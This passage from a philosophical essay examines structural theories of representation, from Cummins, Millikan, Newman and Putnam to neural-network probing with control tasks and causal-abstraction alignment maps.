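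The Tower Bridge picture also requires that we can specify the function on the upper span independently of the system that simulates it. We can specify addition without mentioning any machine, and mechanics without mentioning any person who has learned it. Computational psychology needs similar specifications of what people do when they recognize faces or decide what to wear. Cummins doubts that these always exist, since there are no special laws of clothing as there are laws of motion. Where there is no such specification, the lower span has no independently specified function to simulate, so he says the picture can't be a complete account of cognition.

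### A chess program with the wrong position

In his later book, *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) gives the target a place within the system itself. He begins with error and works back to representation, hoping to avoid the disjunction problem. He argues that earlier theories used one factor where they needed two. What a representation is true of must be independent of what a system applies it to, since the system makes a mistake when the two differ.

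The main example is a chess program that stores a position as a table with an entry for every square. The program has a king, a bishop and a knight left against a lone king. In the current position, P1, the lone king is at row 1, column 7, and the program's own king is at row 3, column 7. The program predicts that the lone king will move into the corner. There it would have no legal move, and if the program left things that way, the game would end in a draw by stalemate. So the program evaluates moving its own king back to row 4, column 6, which would let the lone king out to row 2, column 8. This sequence of three moves is M, and the position it leads to is P2.

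To evaluate M, the program's look-ahead routine needs a table that represents P2. Suppose it instead builds a table that represents P3, which is a stalemate. The routine then wrongly evaluates M as leading to stalemate and rejects the king's move.

The content of the table is P3, because P3 is the position that satisfies it. Its target is P2, because the routine produced it to represent the position after M. Cummins defines error as this kind of mismatch between content and target. The table is not wrong in itself, since the same table would be correct in the part of the program that tracks the current position if the board were in P3.

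Targets come from mechanisms that Cummins calls intenders, each of which has the function of representing a particular thing. A programmer might create a variable called CURRENT_POSITION and write the rest of the program on the assumption that whatever is stored there represents the current position. This assumption and the actual state of the board together determine the target. A program might misrepresent the outcome of a bad move, so reject the move, and win because of it. The target is therefore not simply whatever the program would have to represent to win.

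Because the target depends on the intender, the same state can be correct in one part of a system and an error in another. Cummins imagines one of Pavlov's dogs, which has learned to expect food when a bell rings. The dog makes no error if the bell produces a representation of food in the mechanism for expected stimuli, but it does make an error if the bell produces that representation in the mechanism for the sound it is hearing now.

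Error in this sense is also different from falsehood. Someone who proves a theorem by contradiction has to represent a false proposition, and would be in error if they represented a true one instead. Cummins illustrates the converse, a true representation that is an error, with a student taking a multiple-choice psychology exam. People recognize letters more easily in words or pronounceable nonsense than alone. Asked for the best description of this effect, the student picks the option that mentions only words. That option is true, but choosing it is an error because the target was the fuller description.

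The distinction also changes what Cummins says about belief. We might say that the chess program believes that the position after M is P3. The program has a table that represents P3 and has applied it to the position after M, but none of its data structures has the content of that belief. Two beliefs with the same content can also have different targets. A mechanism for representing what is in the basket might produce a representation of the cat, and a mechanism for representing where the cat is might produce a representation of the basket. Either way, the system believes that the cat is in the basket. But each representation, however accurate, would be an error if the other mechanism produced it.

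The table represents P3, and not some other position, because it is isomorphic to P3. On the 1996 theory, a representation represents everything to which it is isomorphic, and does so equally. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, holds that the positive account of representation changed very little between the two books, and that the main innovation was the treatment of error. The role of use seems to have changed more. On the 1989 theory, a bug elsewhere in the program could stop a data structure from representing an opponent's hand. On the 1996 theory, the table represents P3 whatever the rest of the program does with it, and its function is relevant only to the target. Cummins needs to separate content from target because a content that shifted with the target could never fail to match it.

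### Millikan's review

The philosopher Ruth Millikan finds much of this familiar in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (2000). Her 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, had also combined isomorphism with biological function, using function to distinguish what a state should represent from what it does represent. She suggests reading "isomorph" wherever Cummins writes "representation". She summarises Cummins as saying that isomorphs explain behaviour because they "stand proxy" for things in the world and guide a system accordingly.

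Millikan's main objection anticipates Isaac's point that a claim of isomorphism has no definite meaning until someone specifies the relations involved. Cummins treats a paper map as either isomorphic to Chicago or not, but both the inked paper and the city contain indefinitely many items and relations that one might pick out.

The chess program has the same problem. Its table could represent any chess position, given a suitable rule for reading it. Suppose the faulty table lists the same four pieces as P2. We can then renumber the squares so that every piece in the table falls where P2 has it. Under this rule the table represents P2 and matches its target, so the program has made no error. Cummins rules this out when he states that the entry for row 1, column 7 concerns that very square, but this statement supplies a reading rule that isomorphism didn't.

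In Millikan's theory, the rule comes from the user, or "consumer", of the representation. A mechanism that produces representations has the function of making them correspond to the world by the rule that the consumer is designed to follow. On Cummins's theory, a representation can be correct even though the system can't use it, for instance because it is upside down in relation to the part that has to read it. Millikan finds it peculiar that content should depend on what a representation is for but not on how the system is supposed to use it.

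Cummins has a reason to resist Millikan's proposal, since he separated content from use to make error possible. But the proposal doesn't seem to make error impossible. The rule for reading chess tables can be the same for every table the program builds while the target changes from one occasion to the next, so the rule doesn't settle which position a given table ought to match. Millikan also appeals to the use for which a system was designed, so a part that misreads a table on one occasion doesn't change what the table represents.

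Cummins and Millikan also disagree about where the structure lies. Cummins looks for it inside each representation, as in a detailed map, and so denies that natural-language sentences represent in his sense. Millikan emphasizes relations between the members of a whole system of representations. A honeybee dances to tell other bees where to find nectar. A single dance has little internal structure, but rotating any dance by 20 degrees also rotates the direction it indicates by 20 degrees. Sentences have this kind of structure too. "John loves Jane" differs from "June loves John" in ways that match differences between the two situations.

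Despite these objections, Millikan thinks isomorphism can do much to explain how action conforms to the world. She ends the review by recommending that we locate some of this isomorphism in how mental representations change and lead to one another, and that we combine Cummins's theory with the insights of the 1989 book to do so.

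## Why shared structure is easy to find

Some seventy years before Millikan complained that Cummins never specified the relations between a paper map and Chicago, the mathematician Max Newman raised a similar but more general objection against Bertrand Russell. Newman argued that if any relation will do, then saying that a collection of things has a certain structure tells us almost nothing about it except how many things it contains.

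### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell asked what we can know about events that nobody perceives. He thought that when we hear two notes of different pitch, we can infer that their causes differ, and that when the notes form a series, we can infer that the causes form one too. But we can't infer what the causes are like in themselves, so Russell concluded that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compares this knowledge to what a blind person could learn about a picture from a description.

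Newman found the view attractive, because it lets us know something about unperceived events without claiming to know their qualities. The trouble lies in the word "only". His objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All we know about the unperceived world is that there is some relation R under which its events have a certain structure W. About R itself we know nothing.
2. Any set of pairs of events counts as a relation between events. (For relations among three or more events, any set of triples counts, and so on.)
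3. Given any collection of things, and any structure with the same number of items, some set of pairs drawn from the collection has that structure.
4. So all we know about the unperceived world is, at most, how many events it contains.

The third premise is easy to prove. We can draw the structure as dots joined by lines, like a group of people with a line between any two who know each other. We then assign one dot to each thing in the collection, in any way we like, and collect the pairs of things whose dots are joined. That set of pairs is the relation we wanted. The second premise came from Russell's own logic, and it is also the definition of a relation used in defining homomorphisms and isomorphisms.

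Newman thought that a claim about structure can be informative if it names the relation. For example, a claim about the structure that acquaintance creates in a group of people can be false, and checking it takes work. But a claim that there is merely some relation or other with a given structure is trivial. Russell accepted this in a letter to Newman of April 1928, writing that his own statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial" and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini 2017) quotes the letter at length.

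### Four states in a chain

The same thing happens with representations inside a device. Suppose a device has four internal states, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄, each leading to the next. The relation "leads to" is then the set of pairs (s₁, s₂), (s₂, s₃) and (s₃, s₄). Four objects are on a kitchen table: an ice cube, a spoon, a cup of tea and a baking dish just out of the oven. Does the chain of states have the same structure as the objects?

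There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match the states to the objects one to one. One of them sends s₁ to the tea, s₂ to the dish, s₃ to the ice cube and s₄ to the spoon. If K is the relation consisting of the pairs (tea, dish), (dish, ice cube) and (ice cube, spoon), then one state leads to another exactly when K holds between their images, so the map is an isomorphism. We can define such a relation for each of the other 23 maps. Of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of ordered pairs on four objects, 24 form a chain of four, one for each map, so any four objects will pass the test.

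The test is even easier to pass with a weaker map, such as an ordinary homomorphism, because the target no longer needs to contain the right number of objects. We can send all four states to the spoon and let K be the single pair (spoon, spoon). Then, whenever one state leads to another, K holds between their images.

Things change once we fix the relation in advance. Here are some facts about the four objects.

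| | Temperature | Age | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cube | 0 °C | 2 hours | 20 g |
| Spoon | 20 °C | 30 years | 40 g |
| Cup of tea | 60 °C | 5 minutes | 300 g |
| Baking dish | 180 °C | 3 years | 1,200 g |

Suppose that when one state leads to another, a map must take the second state to the next object up in temperature from the first state's object. Only one of the 24 maps meets this requirement, the one that takes the states in order to the ice cube, the spoon, the tea and the dish. The requirement also makes it possible for the claim of shared structure to be false. If the spoon had been in the tea long enough to reach the same temperature, the objects would not form a chain of four, and no map would work.

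But age is also a respectable way to order the objects, and it gives the sequence tea, ice cube, dish, spoon. If "next older than" is also allowed, a second map is an isomorphism, and s₁ stands for the tea instead of the ice cube. "Next cooler than" allows a third, with the dish first. Weight raises a different difficulty, because these objects happen to have the same order by weight as by temperature. On this table, "next hotter than" and "next heavier than" are therefore the same set of pairs. The same map fits both, so we can't tell from the map whether the device represents temperature or weight.

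### Richard Nixon in the adding machine

Cummins met the same problem with his contrived function f′, which is addition with Richard Nixon in place of the number 5. For example, f′(2, 3) is Nixon, and f′(1, Nixon) is 6. The numbers with Nixon in place of 5 have the same structure under f′ as the ordinary numbers have under addition. If we interpret a pocket calculator's "5" as Nixon and every other numeral in the usual way, the calculator instantiates f′ perfectly. It seems to follow that the calculator represents Nixon whenever someone presses 2 + 3.

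In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins replies that "5" doesn't track Nixon through any natural process. Only f′, which somebody made up, ties Nixon to the number 6. He adds that he is embarrassed to have "no general account" of what makes f′ an illegitimate target.

This reply doesn't seem to give Cummins a reason to exclude f′. No natural process acts on the number 5 either. Arithmetic ties 5 to 6, so he would need to explain why arithmetic is a proper source of order and f′ isn't. He can't object that someone designed f′ to suit the machine, because anybody can define f′ without having a machine in mind. Limiting how much calculation the interpretation may involve wouldn't exclude Nixon, since replacing one item takes no calculation. Appealing to use wouldn't help either, since on his view a robot will collect rubbish just as well under either of two isomorphic interpretations.

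Still, nearly everyone will agree with Cummins that the Nixon interpretation is a cheat. It is the same cheat as K, because in both cases we choose the map first and then define the target's relations so that the map preserves them.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied this kind of construction to whole scientific theories. He considered an ideal theory that has passed every test anyone could make. A realist holds that it might still be false. Logicians call a collection of items a model of a theory if some assignment of relations to the theory's predicates makes all its sentences true of those items. Provably, every consistent first-order theory, one that generalises about items but not about their properties, has a model with no more items than there are whole numbers. If the world contains as many objects as the model has items, we can pair them up and let each predicate apply to objects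 whenever it applies to their partners. The ideal theory is then true of the world. Putnam concluded that it couldn't be false, whatever the world is like. Landini points out that Russell's own theories were not first-order, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but Newman's third premise uses the same pairing method.

### Methane and the choice of items

Newman took the events as given and left the relations open. The philosopher of science Roman Frigg thinks the choice of items is open too. His example, in *Scientific Representation and the Semantic View of Theories* (2006), is a methane molecule, which has a carbon atom at the center and four hydrogen atoms at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. In some problems, such as how the molecule behaves at a semipermeable membrane, only its shape matters. Frigg asks what structure that shape has.

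One way to describe the structure of a tetrahedron is to take the corners as the items and relate two corners when an edge joins them. This gives four items and six related pairs, since every corner is related to every other. Another way is to take the edges as the items and relate two edges when they meet. This gives six items and twelve related pairs, since each edge meets every other edge except the one opposite. The two structures can't be isomorphic, because they have different numbers of items. They also carry different information. The three edges that meet at a corner all touch one another, but so do the three edges around a face, so someone who knew only which edges meet couldn't tell the corners from the faces.

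Frigg distinguishes the methane example from Newman's result because Newman's relations can be arbitrary lists of pairs, whereas both structures of methane reflect real features of the molecule. We have no more reason to count the molecule's corners as objects than its edges. We face the same choice about what to count as an object in the solar system, which we can treat as ten spinning spheres or as a vast number of atoms.

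The same issue arises in ecology, where a well-known model gives the density of a population in the next generation as x′ = Rx(1 − x), with x the present density and R the growth rate. If R is 2 and the density is now 0.2, it will be 0.32 in the next generation and about 0.44 in the one after. When the model is applied to a population of insects, its items are whole generations rather than individual insects, which would be the more obvious choice. The population has the model's structure only if we describe it as a series of non-overlapping generations that reproduce at a constant average rate. In a real ecosystem, thousands of species may interact, and the model compresses all those interactions into the term −Rx².

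Frigg concludes that a thing has a structure only under some more concrete description, much as a person can play a game only by playing a particular one, such as chess or football. When two things are related, the relation is always something specific, such as being hotter, being heavier, or being joined by an edge. Nguyen and Frigg (2017), in *Mathematics is not the only language in the book of nature*, call these more concrete descriptions structure-generating descriptions and hold that they are physical descriptions of the target.

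The methane example raises a milder problem than Newman's. Once we choose corners as the items and sharing an edge as the relation, the molecule determines which pairs are related, and we can be wrong about which they are. But the example does refute the idea that a target has a single structure to compare a vehicle with. It also shows that specifying the relation doesn't always leave only one isomorphism. The kitchen objects have only one order by temperature, but every corner of the tetrahedron is related to every other in the same way, so if four dots in a diagram stand for the corners, all 24 ways of matching dots to corners are isomorphisms.

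### Models that match other models

The question of where the target's structure comes from leads to a broader objection. An isomorphism holds between two structures, and philosophers of science usually treat structures as mathematical objects. A cup of cooling tea isn't a mathematical object. If a scientific model represents something by having the same structure, then what it represents seems to be another mathematical object rather than the tea. Bas van Fraassen calls this the loss of reality objection, and Vos (2021), in *Structuralism and the Quest for Lost Reality*, calls it the problem of lost reality.

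Scientists usually compare their theories with mathematics. Someone who studies the tea takes thermometer readings, discards the faulty ones and draws a smooth curve through the rest. Philosophers call this curve a data model. An equation for cooling can share its structure with the curve without any mystery, but how the curve relates to the tea is harder to explain.

In *Representation*, Van Fraassen (2006) raises the problem by asking what it means to embed phenomena in an abstract structure, and argues that realist answers fail under scrutiny. His own solution, in a 2008 book, concerns what a person can consistently say. It is odd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although both halves could be true. Van Fraassen thinks it is similarly self-defeating for a scientist to say that a theory fits her data model of the tea but doesn't fit the tea, because for her, in that situation,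 the two claims have no practical difference. *Models and representation in Bas Van Fraassen's empiricist structuralism* traces the solution to an indexical element, something like the "my" in "my data", which every claim of the form "X represents Y" is supposed to contain.

This argument has not persuaded many of the critics. Nguyen (2016), in *On the Pragmatic Equivalence between Representing Data and Phenomena*, argues that it depends on a false premise about what people commit themselves to when they represent something. That seems right, since a student can plot the tea's temperature from readings she suspects are wrong, and the result is still a plot of the tea's temperature. Vos adds that even a successful argument of this kind would only limit what scientists can assert, and would not explain how an equation can share a structure with tea. Frisch, in *Users, Structures, and Representation*,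 is more sympathetic, but faces the awkward consequence that a theory would seem to apply only to phenomena that somebody has already modelled.

In *Scientific Structuralism*, Katherine Brading and Elaine Landry argue that shared structure can explain how a theory connects to a data model, but not how a data model connects to the world. They say that a theory "presents" kinds of objects, such as electrons in general, through the structure its models have in common, but that representing particular electrons takes something more. They object that van Fraassen identifies the phenomena with the data models without justifying the identification. Structural realists, who think the world itself supplies the structure, at least have the argument that the success of science would be a miracle if theories and the world had no structure in common. But this argument doesn't explain in detail how data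 models come to share structure with the phenomena. Because "a stance itself is not a justification," as they put it, Brading and Landry prefer to start from data models and make no claim about what lies below them.

Vos wants to keep the structural account even for the link to physical systems, but suggests that we stop reading it as a claim about what those systems are. When a philosopher of science writes down a structure for the tea, she is representing the tea for her own purposes, much as a scientist would, and she needn't hold that the tea is a structure. The mismatch between tea and mathematics then disappears. For Vos, the structure represents the tea only because it lets her reason about the tea. This may well be a reasonable view of representation, but it means that the last link, from the structure to the tea, doesn't depend on shared structure, which is close to what Brading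 and Landry said. Vos also leaves open which structure we should assign to a given system, which was the problem with methane.

A simpler reply is that physical things can have structure without being mathematical. In measurement theory, one of the two structures consists of the weights themselves, related by how they compare on a balance. Vos considers a version of this reply, on which a system isn't a structure but instantiates one, and objects that it instantiates too many. That objection is fair, but it concerns a different problem. If a map can run directly from weights to numbers, reality isn't lost, though we still have to say which weights and which relation we mean.

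### Restricting the relations

One response to all of these problems is to stop counting every set of pairs as a relation. Being hotter than something is a real relation between a dish and a cup of tea, whereas K is just a list of pairs. If a structural correspondence has to preserve real, natural or causal relations, most of the 24 maps fail, and so does the one involving Nixon.

Newman anticipated this and thought it would exclude too little. He first considered a rule against "fictitious" relations, which have no property except that they hold between the things they hold between. K is fictitious in this sense. But suppose we name one of the objects *a* and the other three α, β and γ. The relation between *a* and each of the others is then "has a name from a different alphabet", a genuine relation that we could check. We could do the same in the kitchen by labelling the objects 1 to 4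 in any order. "Has the next number on its label" would be a real relation, and any of the 24 maps could preserve it.

So the rule has to exclude trivial relations as well as fictitious ones, and somebody has to say which relations are trivial. Russell had used the word "important" in a similar context. Newman thought this hopeless for events that nobody perceives, because we would know only which events the rival relations hold between. Importance would then have to be a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which he called absurd. He also pointed out that a list of important relations wouldn't be enough. We would need evidence that some structures are *not* produced by any relation on the list, and our experience of ordinary objects suggests the opposite. We can order the things on a kitchen table by heat, age, weight, price, hardness or distance from the door, and with enough such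 relations we may reach many of the 24 orders without using a trivial or fictitious relation.

Newman's own solution was to say that we are directly aware of at least one relation, a kind of closeness in space and time, and that we know the structure of the world with respect to it. Russell proposed something similar in his letter. He wrote that he had always assumed that "co-punctuality" can hold between events we perceive and events we don't. (Five events are co-punctual when some region is common to all of them.) Landini argues that this was a small concession, and that Russell could still hold that we know only the structure of unperceived events, since co-punctuality reveals nothing about their nature. Newman thought that if we can know one relation directly, we might also be able to know other things that aren't structural.

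David Lewis gave the best-known modern version of the reply in 1984, against Putnam. He held that some relations are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them, and that a theory's words can refer only to relations that are natural enough. G. H. Merrill had already argued in 1980 that not every contrived set of objects corresponds to a physical property. According to Landini, Putnam's side answers that "physical" is one more word in the theory, and that what it applies to depends on which predicates the theory adopts, which can be reinterpreted like its other words. Landini calls the result "something of a stalemate".

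The stalemate seems less serious than it sounds. Lewis requires the relation to be natural, whether or not anyone has described it that way. If he is right about the world, Putnam's reinterpretations fail even if Putnam could reinterpret any words we used to say so. But this doesn't tell us how to recognise a natural relation. It also does little to solve the problem of the kitchen table, since heat, age and weight are all natural by most people's standards.

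Causal connections can further narrow down which relation the device represents. Suppose a heat sensor sets the device's state for each object. If we pour away half the tea and keep the rest at 60 degrees, the state stays the same, although the tea now weighs less. If we let the tea cool, the state changes. The causal connection therefore distinguishes "next hotter than" from "next heavier than", even when they hold between exactly the same pairs, because it depends on what would happen if things were different, which a list of pairs leaves out. It also rules out age. But it doesn't settle which point in the causal chain the device represents. The tea's temperature, the heat that reaches the sensor and the sensor's own temperature could all increase in the same order across the objects, and each is a cause of the device's state.

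Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, proposes that causal history determines what a state picks out, and structure determines what the state attributes to it. A representation needs both, as a sentence needs a subject and a predicate. The abundance of isomorphisms is then less of a problem, since a predicate such as "is hot" is not considered defective for applying to many things. But structure no longer explains why a representation is about one thing and not another. The appeal to causes may also face problems, since *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection extends to every causal theory of perception.

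### Does the objection dissolve?

Isaac thinks the objection rests on a confusion. People who claim an isomorphism in science or mathematics have particular relations in mind before they start, and don't just mean that *some* relation or other will make the map work. Isaac gives the example of the whole numbers and the fractions, which are not isomorphic in their usual order. We could list the positive fractions as 1, 1/2, 2, 1/3, 3 and so on, and order them by their place in that list. Under this new order, they are isomorphic to the whole numbers. But that doesn't refute the original claim, which was about the usual order.

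Isaac accuses Putnam of changing the question in this way. In 1988 Putnam argued that every physical system carries out every simple computation, because we can divide the system's history into stages and label them to match the steps of any program. A stone that lies in the sun for three minutes passes through the states A, B and A, if "A" means whatever condition it is in during the first or third minute and "B" means its condition during the second. Isaac thinks this shows only that we can define a mathematical model of the stone that has the required states, not that the stone itself had them before we labelled its stages.

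David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, by contrast, recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in the late 1950s. They knew that the cells were connected to the eye, so they had reason to expect some correspondence between the cells' activity and the scene in front of the cat, but they didn't know which features of the scene mattered. The cells didn't respond to spots of light, dark spots or other images. Then one day Hubel and Wiesel pushed a slide too far into the projector, and a cell fired as the slide's edge moved across the screen as a line. The cells were responding to edges moving at particular angles. Hubel and Wiesel couldn't have stipulated this result and had to look for it among the features that affected the cat's eye.

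Isaac draws two conditions from cases like this. The relations have to be candidates before anyone constructs the map, and there has to be some reason to expect the map to hold, such as a mechanism that produces it. Unlike Lewis, Isaac doesn't require the relations to have a special status in the world. They are special because of their role in an investigation, where the design of an experiment or the mathematics available at the time may limit which relations are considered. A scientist who claims that two things share a structure relies on these limits, so the claim isn't empty, even if structure is all she ends up knowing.

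This is a good answer to anyone who says that scientists' claims of isomorphism are trivial. It doesn't really contradict Newman, who also held that structural claims are informative once we name the relation. Isaac agrees that structure needs something prior to it, but disagrees about what that is. An appeal to what investigators have accepted also fits some vehicles better than others. It fits a subway map, because people choose what the lines stand for. But a cell in a cat's brain presumably responded to moving edges before anyone put an electrode near it. If the cell represented those edges, its content can't have depended on which relations Hubel and Wiesel were prepared to accept. Isaac does say that the limits on mental representations are physiological, ecological and evolutionary. For the cat, then, facts of those kinds have to select the relations that the isomorphism preserves.

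## How much work the interpretation may do

Even when everyone agrees on the target and its relations, a bad interpretation can make a machine seem to do something it doesn't do. Multiplication isn't a contrived target like the one that includes Richard Nixon, yet we can read an ordinary adding machine as a multiplier if we do the multiplying ourselves in the interpretation. In *Interpretational Semantics*, Cummins requires interpretations to be direct, which should exclude such readings, but it is hard to say how much work an interpretation may do before it stops being direct.

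### Reading an adding machine as something else

Suppose the keys of an adding machine have their usual meanings, and we want the display to give products. Pressing 2 + 2 displays "4", which is also the product of 2 and 2. But pressing 1 + 3 also displays "4", which would now have to mean 3. No single meaning for "4" covers both cases, so we have to multiply the two numbers entered and declare that the display means the result. The display contributes nothing to the answer, and anyone who can interpret it this way can already multiply, so Cummins asks why they would use the machine.

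Requiring the map to preserve structure rules out this example. Any number times zero is zero, and no number behaves that way under addition, so the two operations have different structures. But the requirement doesn't rule out Cummins's next case, in which the keys keep their usual meaning and a display of n stands for 2πn. Pressing 2 + 3 brings up "5", which now stands for 10π, or about 31.4, the correct value of 2π(x + y). The same holds for every other pair of numbers, so by Cummins's formula the machine instantiates this function, even though it only adds and we multiply by 2π when we interpret the display.

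A ban on interpretations that include the target calculation would still allow a lookup table. An eight-digit machine accepts about 10¹⁶ pairs of numbers, so in principle somebody could print a table of the product of every pair. Making the table would require multiplication, but using it would not. Cummins suggests that looking something up is a form of computation. Excluding tables for that reason may be too strict, because a slide rule also depends on one. It adds lengths, and its printed scales amount to a table of logarithms that somebody had to calculate, but nobody denies that it multiplies. The difference may be that its scales have one mark for each number instead of one entry for each pair, so sliding them is still needed to combine the numbers.

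A rule against ignoring the display is just as easy to evade. We could multiply the entries as before, but treat a display of "5" as meaning that there is no answer. We would then have to check the display every time, but we would still do almost all of the computation ourselves.

Despite these cases, Cummins doesn't ban complicated interpretations altogether, because some adding machines work in base 3. In base 3 the columns stand for ones, threes and nines, so 14 is "112" and 11 is "102". If we enter these, the machine displays "221". Most of us have to work out 2 × 9 + 2 × 3 + 1 to get 25, which is harder than adding 14 and 11, but the machine has certainly added. Someone who grew up with base 3 would read the answer immediately. With enough practice, someone might also come to "read" products off the display of an ordinary adding machine, but that wouldn't make it a multiplier.

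Cummins therefore wants directness to depend on "the complexity (or something)" of the interpretation function, not on what a particular reader finds hard. He doesn't define this complexity but assumes that a definition exists, on the grounds that the standard explanation of why adding machines add is correct and requires one. This argument will persuade people who already accept that explanation, but they can't use it to decide which interpretations to reject.

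### Simplicity and cost

Egan points out that mappings are easy to find. On what she calls the received view of mental representation, a state must also have some natural relation to what it represents, such as a causal link or an evolutionary function. Another approach is to limit how complicated the mapping may be.

One way to measure how much work an interpretation does is to count the steps it takes to apply. If applying it takes as many steps as computing the target function, the interpretation could have computed the function unaided, so its right answers are no evidence about the system. An undated forum comment, *By virtue of what property do these representations have the content*, makes a similar argument about the motions of molecules. Someone can transform the motions until they match addition, but if the transformations are convoluted enough, the answers come from the interpreter,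 not the molecules.

But base 3 fails this test. With the methods taught at school, doubling the number of digits roughly doubles the work of adding two numbers, but it roughly quadruples the work of converting a number from base 3 to base 10. For long numbers, the interpretation therefore takes far more work than the addition. A defender of the test could say that the machine's states stand for numbers, not for decimal numerals, and that someone who writes in base 3 can interpret them just by copying the digits. That seems right, but the amount of work then depends on the notation, and we would need a rule about which notations to allow.

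We could instead measure how long the interpretation is when written out. The forum comment suggests this measure when it calls the convoluted interpretation "probably ever-expanding". A lookup table needs a new entry for every new problem, while the rule for reading base 3 stays the same length however many sums we do. But a short interpretation can still do all the computing, as the rule "ignore the display and multiply the two entries" does.

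The table compares the four readings. The last column covers what would happen if someone crossed the display's wires at random, so that its output no longer depended on the sum in any regular way.

| Reading of the machine | Short to state? | Cheap to apply? | Would a scrambled display spoil it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, by multiplying the entries | Yes | No | No |
| Product, by lookup table | No | Yes | No |
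| 2π(x + y) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sum, in base 3 | Yes | No, for a decimal reader | Yes |

The length of a reading and the work needed to apply it can't separate the first reading from the last, even in combination, but scrambling the display can. Scrambling leaves both product readings intact, because they never used the display, and ruins the base-3 reading. It also ruins the 2π reading, which seems fair, since the machine supplies the sum and we supply only the factor. The test doesn't define directness either, because dependence on the display comes in degrees. A reading on which "5" means "no answer" depends on the display slightly, so we would still have to decide how much dependence is enough.

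### Probes that learn the task

A calculator has an intended interpretation because, as *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) points out, people who build computers choose the decoding map and know it before the machine runs. Nobody chooses a decoding map for a neural network that learns from data. The network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers have to find out what these stand for. One common method is to train a probe, a separate function that predicts some quantity from the activations. For example, a probe might be trained to predict from a language model's activations whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

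The choice of probe raises Cummins's problem again. Suppose a network receives two pictures and has two activations, which are (0, 0) or (1, 1) when the pictures match and (0, 1) or (1, 0) when they don't. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off. No choice of weights and cut-off gets all four cases right, so a linear probe would miss information that the activations contain. A more powerful probe could get all four right, but it might do equally well on a network that stored the two pictures without comparing them, because the probe could do the comparing.

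Networks sometimes store information non-linearly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its length encodes the position. They knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a variable affecting its behaviour non-linearly.

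*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) was an early attempt to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than from the model's representation. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 used for parts of speech, so that "dog" might always get label 17. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are their results, in per cent, for probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo.

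| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the large one memorises so well that its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

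Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected limits on the power of probes. They took the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, which is how much knowing the activations reduces our uncertainty about the label. A weak probe underestimates this, so researchers should use the best probe they can find. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. But they also prove a result that is awkward for the view. If no two sentences give exactly the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. The network's contribution must then be to make that information easier to extract, and they say that ease of extraction still needs a more formal definition, much as directness did when Cummins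 left it.

Another problem is that accuracy on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy drops substantially when the probe reads a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Even so, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random labels for parts of speech, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents them as the baseline for judging a probe.

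### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Probes only read activations, so even a good one can't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. In causal abstraction, a stricter method, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

A network might be trained to answer "yes" if two pairs of shapes both match or both don't, and "no" otherwise. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. For two circles followed by a star and a moon, the network should answer "no". To test the algorithm, researchers run the network again on an input whose first pair doesn't match. They copy the activations that supposedly store whether the first pair matches from the second run into the first, and let the network finish. In the algorithm, neither pair would now match, so the network should answer "yes".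 The proportion of such swaps that give the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The activations to copy are rarely a neat group of units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers of the same length. They swap some of the new numbers and convert back. For a network trained on this matching task, Geiger and others found in earlier work that a rotation was enough. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be so simple, though, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be anything. They proved that a perfect alignment then exists between any algorithm and any network, given five assumptions:

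1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The fifth assumption makes the theorem narrower than "any algorithm and any network" suggests. For example, it doesn't imply that a multiplication algorithm can be aligned with a network that adds. But it does imply that the method can't distinguish between algorithms for the same task, which is what researchers wanted it to do.

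The proof works much like Cummins's lookup table. Because no information is lost, the activations in a layer identify the input. The map can therefore compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, store it in one of the new numbers, and keep the information about the input in another. When researchers swap the value and convert back, the map outputs activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output.

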